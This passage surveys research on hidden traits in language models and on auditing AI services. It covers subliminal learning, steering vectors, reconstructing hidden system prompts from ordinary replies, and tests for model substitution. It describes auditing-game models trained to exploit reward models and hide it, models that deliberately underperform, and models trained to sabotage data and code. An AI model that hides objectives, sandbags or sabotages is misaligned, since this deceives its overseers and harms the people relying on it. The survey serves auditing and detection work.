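Morgulis and Hewitt built on an effect called subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025. In their main experiment, a "teacher" model told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed any reference to the trait and trained a "student" copy of the same model on the remaining data. The student came to prefer owls too. They found the same effect with computer code and written-out reasoning.

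The effect mostly failed when teacher and student had different base models. Cloud and colleagues' theory explains why. If the two models start with the same weights, then under certain conditions, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with the change in the teacher's weights.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific explanation. They found that a hidden instruction to love an animal acts much like a single steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's outputs. When they kept the instruction but removed the vector from the teacher's activations, almost none of the preference passed to the student. Students also learned random vectors with no recognisable meaning. The explanation is incomplete, because undoing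 the shift along the learned vector left somewhat less than half of the student's new preference in place.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared starting point makes the effect much stronger but isn't strictly necessary. They varied what the teacher and student had in common and counted how many students showed a stronger preference than every control student. The table gives their results for Pythia 160M, a small open model.

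| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not the starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even across different model families, 14 per cent of students beat every control, with a median gain of 2.5 points. That is more than expected by chance, but far below the effect within one model.

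Tang and colleagues also tested how much of the signal lay in how often each number appeared. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, so that each number appeared as often as before but did not depend on the prompt or on the other numbers. This preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in Pythia and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo, another open model. In some models, much of the hidden preference therefore lies in how often the model writes each number, although nobody reading the numbers would recognise it as a preference for an animal.

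Skills can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen model to count letters until it was 97.6 per cent accurate, then trained student models on other text it wrote. In the better of two set-ups, a student with the same base model reached 59.8 per cent on letter counting, a gain of 32.5 points. A Nemotron student, from a different model family, scored 9.5 per cent, about the same as before, although direct training on letter counting raised its score to 80.9 per cent.

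Researchers disagree about which training methods produce the effect. Blank and colleagues saw it only when they used both LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the student instead of all its weights, and a particular class of optimiser. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) also attributes the effect to LoRA. But Morgulis and Hewitt produced it without either condition, as did Tang and colleagues.

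This kind of transfer gives an outsider a second model with the hidden trait, but it doesn't show whether the trait came from a steering vector, a prompt or earlier training.

### Guessing a hidden prompt from ordinary replies

Many services put a hidden "system prompt" before the user's message. In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) trained a small model to reconstruct this prompt from the service's replies. Its input is only the text of replies to ordinary questions, not to attempts to trick the service into revealing its instructions.

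The researchers first trained the method on 30,000 user prompts, with 64 replies to each from Llama 2 7B Chat. It reproduced the exact wording of 21 per cent of 1,000 new prompts. When they applied it to replies from GPT-3.5 without retraining, the figure fell to 9 per cent. Results with 256 replies per prompt were about the same as with 64.

The reconstructions were usually close in meaning, with an average similarity of 96.7 out of 100 on Llama. However, inexact reconstructions can also score high on this scale. An earlier method averaged about 86 without ever reproducing a prompt exactly.

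To reconstruct system prompts, the researchers trained a model on replies from GPT-3.5. GPT-4o judged that 99 per cent of the reconstructed prompts would produce similar outputs to the originals. But GPT-3.5 had written both the training and test prompts from the same kind of instructions. On 29 real prompts from OpenAI's store of custom chatbots, the figure was 66 per cent. That result is a better guide to how the method would perform in practice, though 29 prompts is a small sample.

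The method can't find an instruction that never affects the replies it uses. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a prompt that makes a model act as a historian until the user types a certain word, then as a technologist. If no user types that word, the method would reconstruct only the historian instruction. The undetectable backdoors described earlier are an extreme case of the same problem.

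### Looking for a planted objective

Auditing games test whether investigators can find a behaviour that someone has trained into a model. In a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. Its developers had trained it to exploit flaws in reward models, the automatic graders that companies use in training, and to hide that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later released an open version of the model so that others could test auditing methods on it (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

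Auditing games give little basis for estimating how often an audit would succeed. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) gives no detection rate because a single team searched ten models for those that deliberately underperformed, and it could not repeat the search once it knew the answers. Several methods that examine a model's internals looked promising, but the researchers tried them only after the game, when they knew which models had been sandbagging.

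In a more recent game, Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data or damaging code. The models did this when Anthropic used them internally but generally not in other settings. Replies collected from ordinary public use would therefore have shown little sign of the sabotage, even though Anthropic had not trained the models to hide it.

### Testing whether the served model is the expected one

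Detecting that something has changed is easier than finding out what. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detection as a two-sample problem. An outsider collects replies from the service and from a reference, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. The reference can be a public copy of the model or the same service at an earlier date.

The test counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt match. If P is the reference and Q the service, the measure of difference is

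D = (average matches within P) + (average matches within Q) − 2 × (average matches between P and Q)

Suppose that, for one-word replies to the earlier sentence about cold weather, the reference writes "overcast" and "grey" equally often, while the service writes "overcast" 80 per cent of the time and "grey" otherwise. Two replies from the reference match with probability 0.5, two from the service with probability 0.68, and one from each with probability 0.5. D is 0.5 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.18. It would be zero if the distributions were the same. As in the green-list presence test, shuffling the replies between the two sets shows whether chance could explain a measured value.

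Gao and colleagues tried this on five open models, using 25 prompts and ten replies per prompt from each source. The alterations included a green-list watermark and several forms of quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money. At a false positive rate of 5 per cent, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent. It was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It always detected when a different model had been substituted, except between close relatives in the Llama family, where it succeeded about three-quarters of the time.

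In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints, each one Llama model offered by one company. The outputs of 11 endpoints (35 per cent) differed from those of Meta's published weights at both precisions the researchers accepted as normal. Each audit cost less than $1. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and their replies seemed less varied than the reference model's. A lower temperature could explain that, as could other changes. The test doesn't identify the cause of a failure, because a watermark, a hidden prompt and a cheaper model can all produce the same result.

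### Cheaper and more specific tests

Running such a test every day requires many queries. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) cut the cost to about a thirtieth by using prompts for which two possible next tokens are almost exactly tied. At a low temperature, a tiny change in the model makes one of them much more likely than the other. If an update raises one token's score by 0.01, its probability rises from 50 to only 50.2 per cent at a temperature of 1, but to 73 per cent at a temperature of 0.01.

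The method needs only the first token of each reply, but the user must be able to set a low temperature. For most of the commercial services tested, finding suitable prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests. The study covered 131 endpoints from 34 providers.

Chauvin and colleagues also list real changes that users were not told about. In 2025, infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded some of Claude's replies for weeks before anyone identified the problem. At their peak, the faults affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. That year, the chatbot Grok also had three incidents involving altered system prompts.

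Other tests look for a particular model's habits. Models are bad at choosing random numbers, as ChatGPT's uneven twenty-sided die showed, and their biases differ from model to model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses one-token answers to such requests to identify models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a test for relays, which pass users' requests on to other companies' models. With 250 requests per audit, the test clearly distinguished a relay that always used the claimed model from one that always used a different model, in all 240 pairings of 16 models.

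A dishonest provider can make detection harder by substituting a cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) is designed to detect this by comparing the returned text with a local copy of the advertised model. It also allows for legitimate differences in temperature, cut-offs and system prompts, which a simple two-sample test could mistake for substitution. A provider might also recognise unusual test questions and send only those to the genuine model (*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, 2025).

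Passing a test is weak evidence that a provider is honest. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. One service's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from OpenAI's own on two benchmarks. According to the paper, a passing result would cover only the prompts tested.

### What each method needs

None of the methods in the table needs token probabilities from the service. When a method uses probabilities, the outsider calculates them on a local copy of the model.

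| Method | Text from the service | Other access needed | What the outsider learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt reconstruction (Zhang and colleagues) | 64 replies | Replies to known prompts, from the same model or a similar one | A prompt with a similar meaning |
| Vector recovery (Morgulis and Hewitt) | 10,000 replies | A copy of the base model, including its activations | A vector close to the original |
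| Trait transfer (Blank and colleagues) | 10,000 replies | A model to train, preferably with the same base | A second model with the trait |
| Two-sample test (Gao and colleagues) | About 250 replies | A copy of the model, or earlier replies | Whether the outputs differ |
| Tied tokens (Chauvin and colleagues) | Usually under 1,500 one-token replies to find suitable prompts, then repeated checks | Control over the temperature | Whether the model has changed |
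| Partial substitution (*API-TAIL*) | Ordinary replies | A copy of the advertised model | Whether another model wrote some replies |

Access to the base model matters most for identifying steering vectors. If the model is open, an outsider may be able to recover a vector from text that seems meaningless. If it is closed, an outsider can use the published methods to detect a change in its behaviour and find a prompt that would explain the change, even if a vector caused it.
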